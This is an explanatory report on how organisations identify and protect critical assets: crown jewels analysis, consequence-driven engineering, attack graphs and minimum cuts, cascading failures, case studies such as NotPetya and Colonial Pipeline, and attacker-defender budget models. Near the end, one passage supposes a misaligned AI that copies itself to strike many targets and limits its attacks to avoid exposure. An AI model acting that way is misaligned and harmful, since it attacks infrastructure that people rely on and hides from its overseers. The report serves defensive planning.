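The gateway moves from fifth place to a tie for first. The backup server's score rises from 13 to 74 because an intruder could tamper with the stored copies and wait for staff to install them. The treatment controller still has the lowest score because it serves only one function, but an intruder could use it to make the water unsafe, so ranking by score alone would put one of the utility's most dangerous machines last.

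Rating assets for misuse raises the number of crown jewels from three to six of the eight assets, and a list that long does little to set priorities. To shorten it, analysts would have to trace which assets an intruder must pass through to reach the others. They should also question the ratings, since the gateway gets 95 everywhere only because this utility lets anyone who connects through it change anything.

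The security company Mitiga makes a related criticism in a blog post. Attackers tend to head for a system administrator's computer because it holds powerful passwords and maps of the network, but a Crown Jewels Analysis will rarely pick it out because the administrator can borrow another if it breaks. Mitiga accepts that such a computer isn't a crown jewel in the usual sense and proposes also identifying the assets on attackers' likely paths. Mitiga is a vendor with an interest in new methods, but the gap is real. If a list has plenty of controllers and servers but no administrator's computer, gateway or backup tool, its compilers probably rated systems only by the harm that losing them would cause.

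### Starting from the worst physical outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, developed a method that starts with the intruder already inside. It is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the adversary has every password, understands the equipment and has ample resources. The team therefore spends little time on how likely an attack is and concentrates on how much damage one could do. The work has four phases:

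1. Consequence prioritisation. The team lists disruptive events that someone could cause by cyber means and scores their severity.
2. System-of-systems analysis. Working backwards from the equipment an attacker would have to affect, the team gathers details of the systems, suppliers and people involved.
3. Consequence-based targeting. The team plans the attack from the adversary's side and looks for points that many routes share.
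4. Mitigations and protections. Engineers try to make the outcome impossible by cyber means. If they can't, they make the attack harder to carry out or easier to detect and recover from.

To score an event, the team rates it 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six criteria and multiplies each rating by a weight. In the laboratory's example for the electricity sector, the area affected, the duration of the outage and the breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3. Safety has a weight of 2, as does confidence in the restored system, and cost has a weight of 1. The maximum score is 70 points, with at most five from cost. Each organisation should set its own weights, and a water utility would probably give safety a higher one.

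Freeman and colleagues test the scale on a real accident. A power interruption knocked out the control system of a new power plant, neither of two oil pumps started, and a steam turbine lost its lubrication as it slowed down. The damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The event scored 38 out of 70, or 54%, and 15 of those points came from the length of the outage. Engineers' records of past accidents like this one are a good source of ideas for what an attacker might try to cause.

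The laboratory's storage tank example best illustrates the preference for using engineering to rule out a bad outcome. A computer controls the pump that fills the tank, and an overflow would be disastrous. Engineers can fit a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An intruder who controls the computer then cannot cause an overflow by cyber means alone.

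At the water utility, engineers might install a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose. This would prevent an overdose whether the intruder came through the gateway, the directory or the controller, so the utility would not have to find every route first. But the intruder could still switch off the dosing and send out untreated water. Engineers would need another safeguard for that, because each physical limit prevents only the outcome they designed it for.

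CCE deals with misuse more directly than simulating failures does, but only when the misuse ends in sabotage. An intruder who kept the pumps running while copying files, or who used the utility's connections to reach a supplier, might cause no event worth scoring. CCE also takes considerable work. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), the laboratory's staff run full engagements with organisations whose services are highly critical to national security, so a small utility would probably have to do most of the work itself.

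### The federal High Value Asset programme

US government agencies have been identifying their High Value Assets since 2015. In December 2018 the Office of Management and Budget widened the definition, so an asset now qualifies if it is valuable to the government or its adversaries, vital to an agency's main mission, or essential to the agency's security and resilience, as a staff directory could be.

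GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) covers the programme's early years. By October 2019 agencies had reported 851 assets, 212 of them in Tier 1, which is for systems critical to both the agency and the nation. Every three years, DHS was supposed to test each Tier 1 asset for weaknesses, for example by scanning it or sending staff fake phishing emails, and separately review its design and its connections to other systems.

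That schedule required about 142 assessments a year. DHS completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in fiscal year 2019, and the programme's manager blamed a lack of resources. Outside assessors and the agencies themselves were meant to review the other 639 assets, but they could not start because DHS had not issued the guidance.

The 134 completed assessments found 196 major or critical weaknesses. Agencies failed to fix 160 of them within the 30-day deadline, and 75 were still open in early October 2019. Some of the delay was hard to avoid, because dividing a network into separate segments can mean redesigning it. One agency expected a single repair to take more than a year. FCW's *Agencies still need help protecting high value assets* (2018) had already reported DHS's finding that agencies needed help understanding the architectural weaknesses in these systems. Listing and testing the most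 important systems was therefore not enough to get them fixed quickly.

Agencies also have to rank individual flaws, using different criteria. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction of Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a June 2026 directive that shortens the time allowed for fixing flaws to three days. Agencies must consider whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much technical control it gives them. None of these criteria measures how much an agency's mission depends on the system, so agencies still need the High Value Asset list.

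### Whom to ask and how far to trace

Kertzner and colleagues point out that often nobody in an organisation fully understands what depends on an asset. Fitzpatrick therefore has senior managers weigh the objectives, senior specialists help to rate the tasks, and IT staff and operators rate the functions and assets. At the water utility, a manager may not know that the pumps depend on the staff directory, and the IT administrator may not know that operators can dose by hand, so either would get the ranking wrong if they filled in the table alone.

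Analysts also have to decide how many layers to trace. A typical MITRE model has 25 to 125 functions and 40 to 200 assets, so the bottom layer has between 1,000 and 25,000 pairs, though the values for many will plainly be zero. If analysts stop at the machines that move and treat water, they will miss the directory. Kertzner and colleagues include supporting services such as authentication, timekeeping and network addressing for this reason. Dragos' *How to Identify Cyber Critical Systems with a Crown Jewel Analysis* uses the term "crown jewels" only for the lowest of its six layers, which contains the data, communication paths and workstations that people need to run the equipment.

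Large organisations cannot examine every system in that much depth. RAND's *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, written for the US Air Force, says that fully assessing every system and mission is impractical. RAND's analysts first map the whole mission, then identify the systems that support it. They say this takes no more than a few months. The utility could likewise trace pumping and dosing in detail and leave the billing office for later.

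A more detailed map is also more useful to a thief, though staff would probably give it a zero if they rated only loss. Freeman and colleagues warn that the information a team collects in the second phase could guide attackers. Even harmless facts can reveal something when combined. If a company advertises for an engineer with experience of one manufacturer's controllers, a reader can guess which controllers it uses. Idaho advises collecting the information anyway and restricting who sees it.

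### How a ranking goes wrong

People who have run a system for years may have fixed ideas about what matters, and Carter and Kertzner (2023) acknowledge in *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* that these ideas can affect the ratings. One sign of this is that every department gives its own system a score of 95. Another is a final list identical to the one managers would have written on the first day, though this is weak evidence on its own because many crown jewels really are well known.

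MITRE asks narrow questions, such as how losing one function would affect one task, because people find it harder to steer the final ranking when they rate only one link at a time. The group then discusses any differences in the ratings until it agrees. The discussion may remove careless errors, but a junior operator may also give in to the plant manager, so it would help to record each person's rating beforehand.

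Idaho's teams discuss outlying scores and record the reasons for each one. They may also change the criteria or weights if the scores are too close together. This is sometimes sensible, but it lets a team adjust the scale until it gets the answer it expected, and only a written record of the changes would reveal this. A simple check is to move each doubtful rating by one level and see whether the list changes. At the water utility, raising the sensors' effect on dosing from 70 to 95 would make them a crown jewel, so staff should examine that rating closely.

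Maps also go out of date. If the last operator who can dose by hand retires, the treatment controller's loss rating for dosing rises from 30 to 95 and the controller becomes a crown jewel, even though the equipment is unchanged. Staff may discover this only during an outage, when the documented workaround fails. Federal agencies must update their asset lists every quarter, while MITRE suggests reusing the model whenever circumstances require it. A small utility could re-rate the affected rows whenever it changes a supplier, major software or a key member of staff, and review the whole table once a year.

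Price and visibility can distort a ranking too. A warning sign is a list that puts expensive equipment or whatever is prominent in the control room at the top and omits the sign-in service and backup server. MITRE's ratings leave out an asset's price, but this helps only if the model includes the cheap assets. Carter and Kertzner say that many organisations lack sufficient inventories and network diagrams, so analysts may have to build these first.

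### Evidence that the methods work

The published case for these methods rests mostly on their users' experience, and none of this work includes controlled evidence that they reduce breaches. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis* cites many years of use on Air Force, Navy and Missile Defense Agency projects. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, an award listing, calls Idaho's method "transformationally effective" in pilots with a large electric utility and a national security platform, but gives no measurements. Neither publication compares breaches at organisations that used the method with breaches at similar organisations that did not. GAO's audit counted assessments and weaknesses rather than breaches.

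Such evidence would be hard to collect because serious attacks on any one organisation's most important systems are rare, and organisations that volunteer for months of analysis are probably already more careful than most. A utility can at least check its own ratings against ordinary outages. If the gateway goes down for a day and engineers cannot reach the pumping stations in time, the gateway's rating of 30 was too low. The misuse ratings are harder to check, because an outage doesn't show what an intruder could have done with a working gateway.

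## Tracing attack routes and dependencies to find the real chokepoints

Analysts can shorten a long list of crown jewels by drawing an attack graph, which shows the machines an intruder has to pass through to reach the others. Each node in the graph is a system or privilege, such as a computer or an administrator's password, and each link is a step an attacker could take from one node to another. A route is a chain of links, and a chokepoint is a node that every route to the target passes through.

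### The cheapest set of links to close

The graph below shows a fictional waterworks, larger than the one in the previous example. An intruder starts at "entry", the public internet, and tries to reach the controller that sets the chemical dose. Staff reach the controller through a jump host, a locked-down computer between the office network and the control network. Every link runs one way, toward the controller, and has a number for the work needed to close it, say in days.

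| Link | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|
| Entry to laptop | 10 |
| Entry to supplier connection | 3 |
| Entry to web server | 5 |
| Laptop to directory | 4 |
| Web server to directory | 2 |
| Supplier connection to jump host | 6 |
| Directory to jump host | 3 |
| Jump host to controller | 8 |

The intruder has three routes. One goes through the supplier connection straight to the jump host. The other two go through the directory, which the intruder can reach from either a laptop or the web server.

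A cut is a set of points or links which, if the defender holds all of them, closes every known route. This graph has several:

| Links closed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All three links out of entry | 18 |
| Entry to supplier connection, laptop to directory, web server to directory | 9 |
| Supplier connection to jump host, directory to jump host | 9 |
| Jump host to controller | 8 |
| Entry to supplier connection, directory to jump host | 6 |

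The cheapest cut, called the minimum cut, costs 6. It leaves open the link from the jump host to the controller, even though the jump host is a chokepoint and closing that link alone would be enough. Closing it might cost 8, partly because staff need the link to do their jobs. Finding a chokepoint therefore doesn't settle where to spend the money.

Checking every possible cut soon becomes hopeless. Five nodes lie between the entry and the controller, which gives 32 ways to divide the graph in two, and every further node doubles the number. Sixty nodes would give more than a billion billion. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956, offers a way around this. Suppose each link is a pipe and its cost is the pipe's capacity. The theorem states that the largest flow the pipes can carry from the entry to the controller equals the cost of the cheapest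 cut:

max |f| = min c(S), where c(S) = Σ c(u, v) over all links from a node u in S to a node v outside S

Here f is any flow that stays within each pipe's capacity and neither gains nor loses water at the nodes in between, and |f| is the amount that reaches the controller. S is any group of nodes that includes the entry but not the controller, and c(S) is the cost of closing every link leading out of the group.

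In the example, the pipes can carry 3 units through the supplier connection and another 3 through the laptop and the directory. All 6 units must cross every cut, so no cut can cost less than 6. The last cut in the table costs exactly 6, so it is the cheapest possible. Its group S consists of the entry, the laptop, the web server and the directory. Standard algorithms find a cheapest cut quickly even in graphs with many thousands of nodes.

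### A route that nobody recorded

Now suppose the backup server accepts connections from the internet and can write to the controller, but it is missing from the map. Closing either of its two links, from the entry or to the controller, would cost 2. A defender who makes the original minimum cut, at a cost of 6, closes three routes but leaves the fourth open to the intruder. The jump host is no longer a chokepoint, so hardening it further would not help.

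Cutting every route in the corrected graph means removing the original two links and either link on the backup route, at a total cost of 8. That is only 2 more than the defender spent, and the defender probably would have paid it if anyone had known about the backup route. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee covers only the routes on the defender's map.

How analysts choose what to map can make this mistake more likely. The small utility's backup server scored low for loss but much higher for misuse, so analysts who mapped only assets with high loss scores would have left it out.

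Wrong costs can mislead a defender too. If the true cost of closing the link from the directory to the jump host is 6, because engineers must redesign part of the network, the lowest-cost cut of the original graph moves to the link between the jump host and the controller. Analysts can give an infinite cost to links that cannot be closed because the organisation depends on them. If every link on a route has infinite cost, no cut has a finite cost, and the defender has to watch that route instead.

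### Closing routes in Active Directory networks

Much of the recent research on attack graphs concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's service for managing sign-ins and permissions on Windows networks, which does the job of the staff directory in the utility example. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical attack. The intruder uses a phishing email to take over the account of a junior employee who has administrator rights on some computer. The intruder then scans that computer's memory, finds the credentials of a more powerful user who is signed in there, and repeats the process until reaching Domain Admin, the account with the highest privileges. Both attackers and defenders use a tool called BloodHound to map the shortest such route.

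Guo's team studied a defender who can close only a fixed number of links, which may be too few to block every route. The attacker sees which links are closed and takes the shortest route left. Each step fails 5% of the time, so a route with x steps succeeds with probability 0.95^x, or about 0.86 for three steps and 0.60 for ten. The defender tries to minimize the attacker's average chance of success across all the accounts where an attack might start.

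This is much harder to compute than a minimum cut, even when every route is short. But Active Directory networks tend to follow the organisation chart, so their graphs look like trees with some extra links, and several of the team's algorithms exploit that shape. Another algorithm works well when there are few closures and few starting accounts. It takes one account's shortest route to Domain Admin. The defender must either close a link on that route or give up on that account, so the algorithm tries each option, moves on to the next route and keeps the best plan it finds.

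A defender who repeatedly closes whichever single link helps most can miss the best combination. In one of the paper's small examples, three starting accounts all lead to the same machine, and two parallel links lead from there toward Domain Admin. A defender who can close two links should close the parallel pair, which stops all three accounts. But closing either one alone achieves nothing because the other stays open, so a defender choosing one link at a time closes the links from two of the starting accounts instead and leaves the third account's route open.

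In a synthetic network of 5,997 nodes, where the defender could close ten links and the attacker could start from any of five accounts, the attacker's average chance of success was 0.308 against the best plan and 0.483 against the shortcut. The shortcut matched the best plan in only one of ten trials. Parallel routes cause its errors. In a version of the network with no loops, which was very close to a tree, it found the best plan every time. The test also gives some support to concentrated defence, since only 339 of the 5,997 nodes had any route to Domain Admin.

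A follow-up paper, *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022), uses a larger network of 12,001 nodes and 45,780 links and assumes a more dangerous attacker, who picks the best of 20 starting points. It reports the following chances of success for the attacker, averaged over ten trials.

| Links the defender can close | Chosen one at a time | Chosen together |
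|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 |

With five closures, choosing links together worked little better than choosing them one at a time. With ten, the defender who chose them one at a time gained nothing from the extra closures, while the defender who chose them together cut the attacker's chance of success by more than two-thirds. Defenders who see no benefit from their first few fixes may therefore be right to continue, if the fixes are part of a plan to close parallel routes together. The attacker's chance fell further, to about 0.02, when the defender spread ten closures' worth of effort at random and the attacker knew only the odds of each link being closed. Random selection would suit monitoring better than permissions, because staff would not want to lose access at random.

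Both papers use synthetic networks because organisations treat their real graphs as sensitive. They also assume the failure rates. The results are good evidence about how to choose links, but they don't estimate any real company's risk.

### Links that stay open and maps that change

Real networks are also larger and less tidy. Many have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of links, according to Ngo's (2026) University of Adelaide doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*. The thesis cites a 2025 report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one route to the most privileged accounts. Companies may start by cleanly separating ordinary and privileged accounts, but administrators grant extra permissions under pressure or sign in to ordinary computers, and each exception can open a new route.

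Security staff often cannot close a link without approval, because someone else's work may depend on it. Most earlier methods assumed that the links an IT administrator would agree to remove were known in advance. Ngo instead tested a software "wizard" that shows the administrator one open route at a time and prompts them to choose a link on it to remove. It continues until no route remains or it reaches its question limit. The goal is to use as few questions as possible, and the best practical method outperformed a simpler approximation on every graph tested, including one from a real organisation. The wizard can guarantee that every route is cut only if the question limit is high enough, and only for routes in the graph it is given.

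Each sign-in changes that graph, because an administrator who logs on to a computer may leave credentials in its memory that an intruder can find. A cut computed from a single snapshot would therefore miss any route that opened later. In another part of the thesis, Ngo combined synthetic networks with real sign-in records and took 1,000 hourly snapshots, covering about 40 days. The defender placed decoys, machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, so that every route over the whole period ran into at least one. The best of these placements left the most time between the first alarm and the loss of Domain Admin.

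Microsoft's guidance for these networks includes a "clean source" principle that everything a system relies on for its security must be as trustworthy as the system itself, because an intruder who controls what the system relies on can eventually control the system. Here, one system depends on another if it fails when the other fails, or if whoever controls the other can control it too. Dependencies that spread failure have their own research literature.

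### How failures spread between networks

Power stations need communications networks to control them, and communications networks need electricity. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), a blackout in Italy in 2003 prompted the best-known model of what can follow. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2010, pair each node in network A with one in network B, so that neither works without the other. A cascade then runs as follows:

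1. Some nodes in A fail at random.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to A's main cluster, and the model counts them as failed.
3. Every failed node in A takes down its partner in B.
4. Nodes cut off from B's main cluster fail as well, and take down their partners in A.
5. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

For networks with random links, one equation gives the outcome. If nodes have k links on average and a share p of A's nodes survives the first step, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

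P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The bracketed term is the chance that a node belongs to its network's main cluster. It is squared because the node and its partner must each belong to the main cluster of their own network. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

Suppose each node has four links on average. In a single network, the large working cluster shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears only when 75% of them have failed. A coupled pair of networks collapses after only about 39% of the nodes in one network have failed, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none. The pair is more fragile with fewer links. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that it needs an average of at least roughly 2.45 links per node to sustain a large working cluster at all, compared with 1 for a single network.

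They also found that a network in which a few hubs have very many links withstands random failures better on its own but becomes more vulnerable when coupled to another network, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. An analyst who ranks power stations by their connections to the grid could therefore protect a major station and overlook the small exchange that controls it.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes cascades right at the point of collapse, where each failing node brings down one other on average. Such a cascade neither dies out quickly nor grows rapidly, so an operator watching its early stages would struggle to tell whether it was about to stop.

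The model is unrealistic because its nodes fail only when they lose connections, while real power lines mostly fail from overload. When a line goes down, its power shifts to other lines according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws and may overload one far away. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014) therefore calculates these flows and typically treats a line as failed once it carries more than 1.2 times its normal load. *Do topological models provide good information about vulnerability in electric power networks?* (2010) compared the two approaches in 40 areas of the eastern American grid and found only a mild correlation between the damage each predicted. Which attacks looked worst also depended on the measure used.

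Modeling the physics of a power grid can reverse the conclusion from Buldyrev's model that coupling always makes matters worse. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) coupled a simulated power grid to a communications network and found that more coupling usually made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could see trouble and respond. The exception was an extreme design in which a communications failure immediately caused a failure in the grid. Buldyrev's model is a good warning that two networks can collapse suddenly when each needs the other at every moment, but I would use an engineer's model of the actual grid to choose which substations to protect.

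### Four points that people misjudged

**German ball bearings (1943).** Allied planners reasoned that almost every weapon with moving parts needed ball bearings. About half of Germany's output came from plants around Schweinfurt, so they looked like a clear chokepoint. After the first American raid in August 1943, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. A second raid in October did more damage, but the attackers lost about 60 bombers and stayed away for four months.

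The Germans drew on stocks, dispersed the factories and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Machine tools had also survived better than the buildings around them. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined the industry's records after the war, found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that continuous attacks would have halted arms production within four months. If he was right, the planners had found a real chokepoint but could not keep it closed for longer than the stocks lasted. Analysts tracing a dependency should therefore record how long the user can manage without it.

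In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military hackers broke into a small Ukrainian software company and used updates to its tax program, M.E.Doc, to distribute destructive malware. Almost any company that filed taxes in Ukraine used the program, but it is hard to imagine an American or Danish list of critical infrastructure including it. The rules of the Section 9 process in the United States excluded commercial software. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

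The attack cost the Danish shipping company Maersk between $250 million and $300 million and forced it to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* traces the infection to a single computer in Odesa, on which a finance executive had asked for the tax program. Maersk had backups of most servers but not of its domain controllers, the machines that run Active Directory. It had about 150 of them, each meant to serve as a backup for the others. The malware wiped all but one, in Ghana, which happened to be offline because of a power cut. A map of Maersk's dependencies might well have shown about 150 substitutes for each controller, even though the same attack could wipe them all.

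The Colonial Pipeline was known to be critical because it carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. In 2021, criminals got into the company's network through an old remote access account that the company believed was no longer in use. They had the password, and the account had no second login check. Their ransomware hit the business network, and the company shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

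The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Trucks, ships and a smaller pipeline replaced only some of the supply. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which the Justice Department later recovered. An attack graph whose only target was control of the pumps could have shown the pipeline as safe, and attackers may in fact have been unable to take control of them. But the graph would have missed that the pumps also depended on the business network, because managers would not run them while they distrusted it.

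**Change Healthcare (2024).** This company passes claims and payments between American insurers, pharmacies and hospitals, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Section 9 notices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it had received one. But the Justice Department knew how much of the industry depended on it, because it had sued in 2022 to stop the insurer UnitedHealth from buying the company. The department lost that suit, which was about competition rather than security.

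Criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote access portal that, again, had no second login check, and released ransomware nine days later. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth later estimated that the attack affected the data of about 190 million people. Rival companies could process claims, but most hospitals in the survey found it difficult to switch to one, and many smaller practices had too little cash to keep paying staff during the weeks that switching could take.

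### The outages of November 2026

Several large systems failed within a few days in November 2026, and two are documented well enough to add to these cases. On 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct American aircraft between airports. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

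The failure started at a remote communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing the router that Duffy told the Senate about. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress the main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. The technician forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

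Before the failure, this router was one of more than 3,600 that the FAA planned to convert, and nothing public suggests anyone considered it special. The weakness was a network design that let one site disrupt most of the others. The backup line carried the failure instead of serving as a substitute. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

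The cause is less certain than the consequences. L3Harris, the contractor, has blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while Bedford has blamed bad installation and improper configuration. On 2 December, Duffy asked for an independent investigation, so the explanation may still change.

Microsoft's failure the day before has a fuller engineering record. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to its Exchange Online email service. The defect had arrived with a fix in July and caused no trouble for over three months. On 12 November three ordinary conditions coincided:

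- some gateway servers were out of service
- traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway
- North American traffic was at its peak

Microsoft says the gateway would normally have handled all three together. But servers began to freeze, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that more than 80% were unresponsive in less than two hours. If all the traffic had kept coming, each remaining server would have received over five times its usual share. This cascade is much more like the failure of overloaded power lines than that of Buldyrev's paired nodes.

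Microsoft knew the gateway was important. The company had divided it into sections to contain failures, but a separate fault let this one spread between them, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, and CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites reports of problems from 74 countries and territories. Teams could switch to another gateway, so its chats and meetings worked for most of that time, but Exchange Online could not switch. The two services looked equally dependent on the gateway but fared very differently, so a dependency map would have needed to record which of them could switch.

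Investigators have found no sign of an attack in either case. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Neither outage would have led defenders to a machine like the one in Odesa, whose failure would have affected only one finance office.

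## Dividing a limited security budget among targets

Closing every route through one network protects one target, but most defenders must divide a single budget among several. Attackers also respond to how that budget is spent, as when a burglar sees a new lock on the front door and tries the window. Attacker–defender models include this response by letting the attacker see the defences before choosing where to attack.

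### Levelling the most valuable targets

Suppose target i is worth v_i to the attacker, and the defender loses the same amount if an attack on it succeeds. Spending x_i on the target reduces an attack's chance of success to exp(−x_i). An attack on an undefended target always succeeds, one unit of spending cuts the chance to 37%, and a second unit cuts it to 14%. The attacker then strikes the one target with the highest expected gain, v_i·exp(−x_i). A defender with budget B wants to make that gain as small as possible:

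minimise the largest v_i·exp(−x_i), subject to Σ x_i = B and every x_i ≥ 0

The solution is to spend on the most valuable target until it is no more attractive to the attacker than the second, then on both until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the money runs out. All the defended targets end up at the same level of attractiveness, L. Targets worth less than L get nothing, because the attacker would still prefer to strike a defended one.

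Suppose a defender has a budget of 2 to divide among three targets worth 100, 40 and 10. To make the attacker's expected gain, L, the same for the top two, the defender's spending must satisfy ln(100/L) + ln(40/L) = 2, so L = √4000/e, or about 23.3. The first target gets 1.46, the second gets 0.54 and the third gets nothing. If the defender spends everything on the first target, the attacker gains 40 by attacking the second. Equal shares are worse still, with an expected gain of 51.3 for the attacker, because a third of the money goes to a target that nobody was going to attack.

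*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of federal terrorism preparedness grants, so about 40% of the money went out in equal shares regardless of risk. A separate programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven to 80 within about a year.

The right number of targets to defend depends on the budget. In the example, the first 0.92 units should all go to the top target, and the third should get nothing until the budget passes 3.69 units. A defender whose budget doubles should therefore reconsider which targets to defend, as well as spend more on those already defended.

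### The price of a missing target

Suppose there is a fourth target, worth 30, that the defender never listed. The attacker hits it instead of the two targets equalized at 23.3, which raises the attacker's expected gain to 30. Spending more on the listed targets would not lower that gain.

If the defender had known about the fourth target, the best result would have been 25.3. Achieving it would have meant moving only 0.17, about 8% of the budget, from the other two targets to the fourth. In this case, searching for missing targets would be worth more than refining the spending on known ones in any way.

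A target can also go unprotected because it is listed with the wrong value. The small utility's backup server, for example, scored 13 for loss but 74 for misuse, so a defender who used only the loss score would leave it unprotected.

### An attacker who strikes everything

The attacker in this model strikes once. Bier suggests that a real attacker might have to choose a single target because an attack could exhaust its resources or lead the defender to detect and disable it. Cheap AI labour weakens the first reason, since an AI that can run many copies of itself may not have to choose. The second reason still applies, and a misaligned AI with much to lose from exposure might strike less often than it could.

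If the attacker strikes every target at once, the defender's expected loss is the sum of all the remaining gains.

| Division of the budget | Attacker strikes the best target | Attacker strikes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Levelled (1.46, 0.54, 0) | 23.3 | 56.5 |
| Everything on the top target (2, 0, 0) | 40.0 | 63.5 |
| Equal shares (0.67 each) | 51.3 | 77.0 |

Levelling is still the best division. With this formula, a little extra spending on a target reduces the loss at a rate equal to the gain remaining there, so the defender should always spend where the most gain remains. This result depends on the formula being exponential. If spending x instead cut the chance of success to 1/(1 + x), the best split of the same budget would be 1.86 and 0.14 against a single strike but 1.45 and 0.55 against a strike on everything.

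The unlisted target now adds its full 30 to the loss, for a total of 86.5. Finding it would help very little, because the best division of the same budget among all the targets still leaves an expected loss of 86.0. The defender could spend a small sum to make the new target unattractive when the attacker had to choose, but that doesn't work against an attacker who strikes everything. The defender therefore needs more money or cheaper protection.

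Repeated attempts can also change the calculation. Hausken, in a later paper also called *Choosing what to protect*, notes that the best-known model of this kind omits the attacker's effort. In the example, an attack on the top target succeeds 23% of the time. If the attacker can make three independent attempts, at least one succeeds 55% of the time, and the expected gain rises from 23.3 to 54.8. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a method that fails against a patched server will usually fail again, but an attacker who can easily vary its methods gets some of this benefit.

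### Assets that work together

The formula treats each target as separate, so a defender with more money can simply go further down a ranked list. This often fails for infrastructure, because the best pair of choices need not include the best single choice. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and puts it in the most central place. If the town could afford two, it would put neither in the centre, so no single ranking of locations gives the best placement for both budgets.

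Their alternative is to model the whole system in three moves:

min over w, max over x, min over y of c·y

The defender chooses which assets to harden (w), the attacker sees this and chooses which to destroy (x), and the operator then runs whatever is left as cheaply as possible (y). The cost c·y includes a penalty for demand that the operator cannot meet. The model therefore calculates an asset's importance as the difference that protecting it makes to the whole system.

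Brown's team tried this on a standard test grid with 69 power lines. The defender could protect eight lines and the attacker could cut four.

| Defence of the test grid | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| Best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best plan protects only two of the four lines that the worst attack would cut. Once that plan is in place, the attacker no longer cuts the other two, because they were worth cutting only in combination with lines that the defender now protects. Protecting all four instead leaves the cost 28% higher than necessary.

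Concentrated defence worked very well in the team's study of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an emergency store of crude oil. An attacker who destroyed both storage sites could cut off all the oil. Protecting a ten-mile zone around each site preserved three-quarters of the system's capacity, no matter how many other places the attacker struck.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the attacker understands the system perfectly, which is cautious because a less informed attacker can only do less damage. Another is that a hardened asset is invulnerable, which is optimistic. The defender also has to guess how many targets the attacker can hit. Brown's team considered ten electrical substations in one region a conservative limit for terrorists, who need people at each site. Such a limit would be much harder to justify for software that can attack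 all of a region's substations through the same flaw.

In 2006 the team could solve the three-move model only for a modest test grid. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) extended it to a realistic transportation network.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

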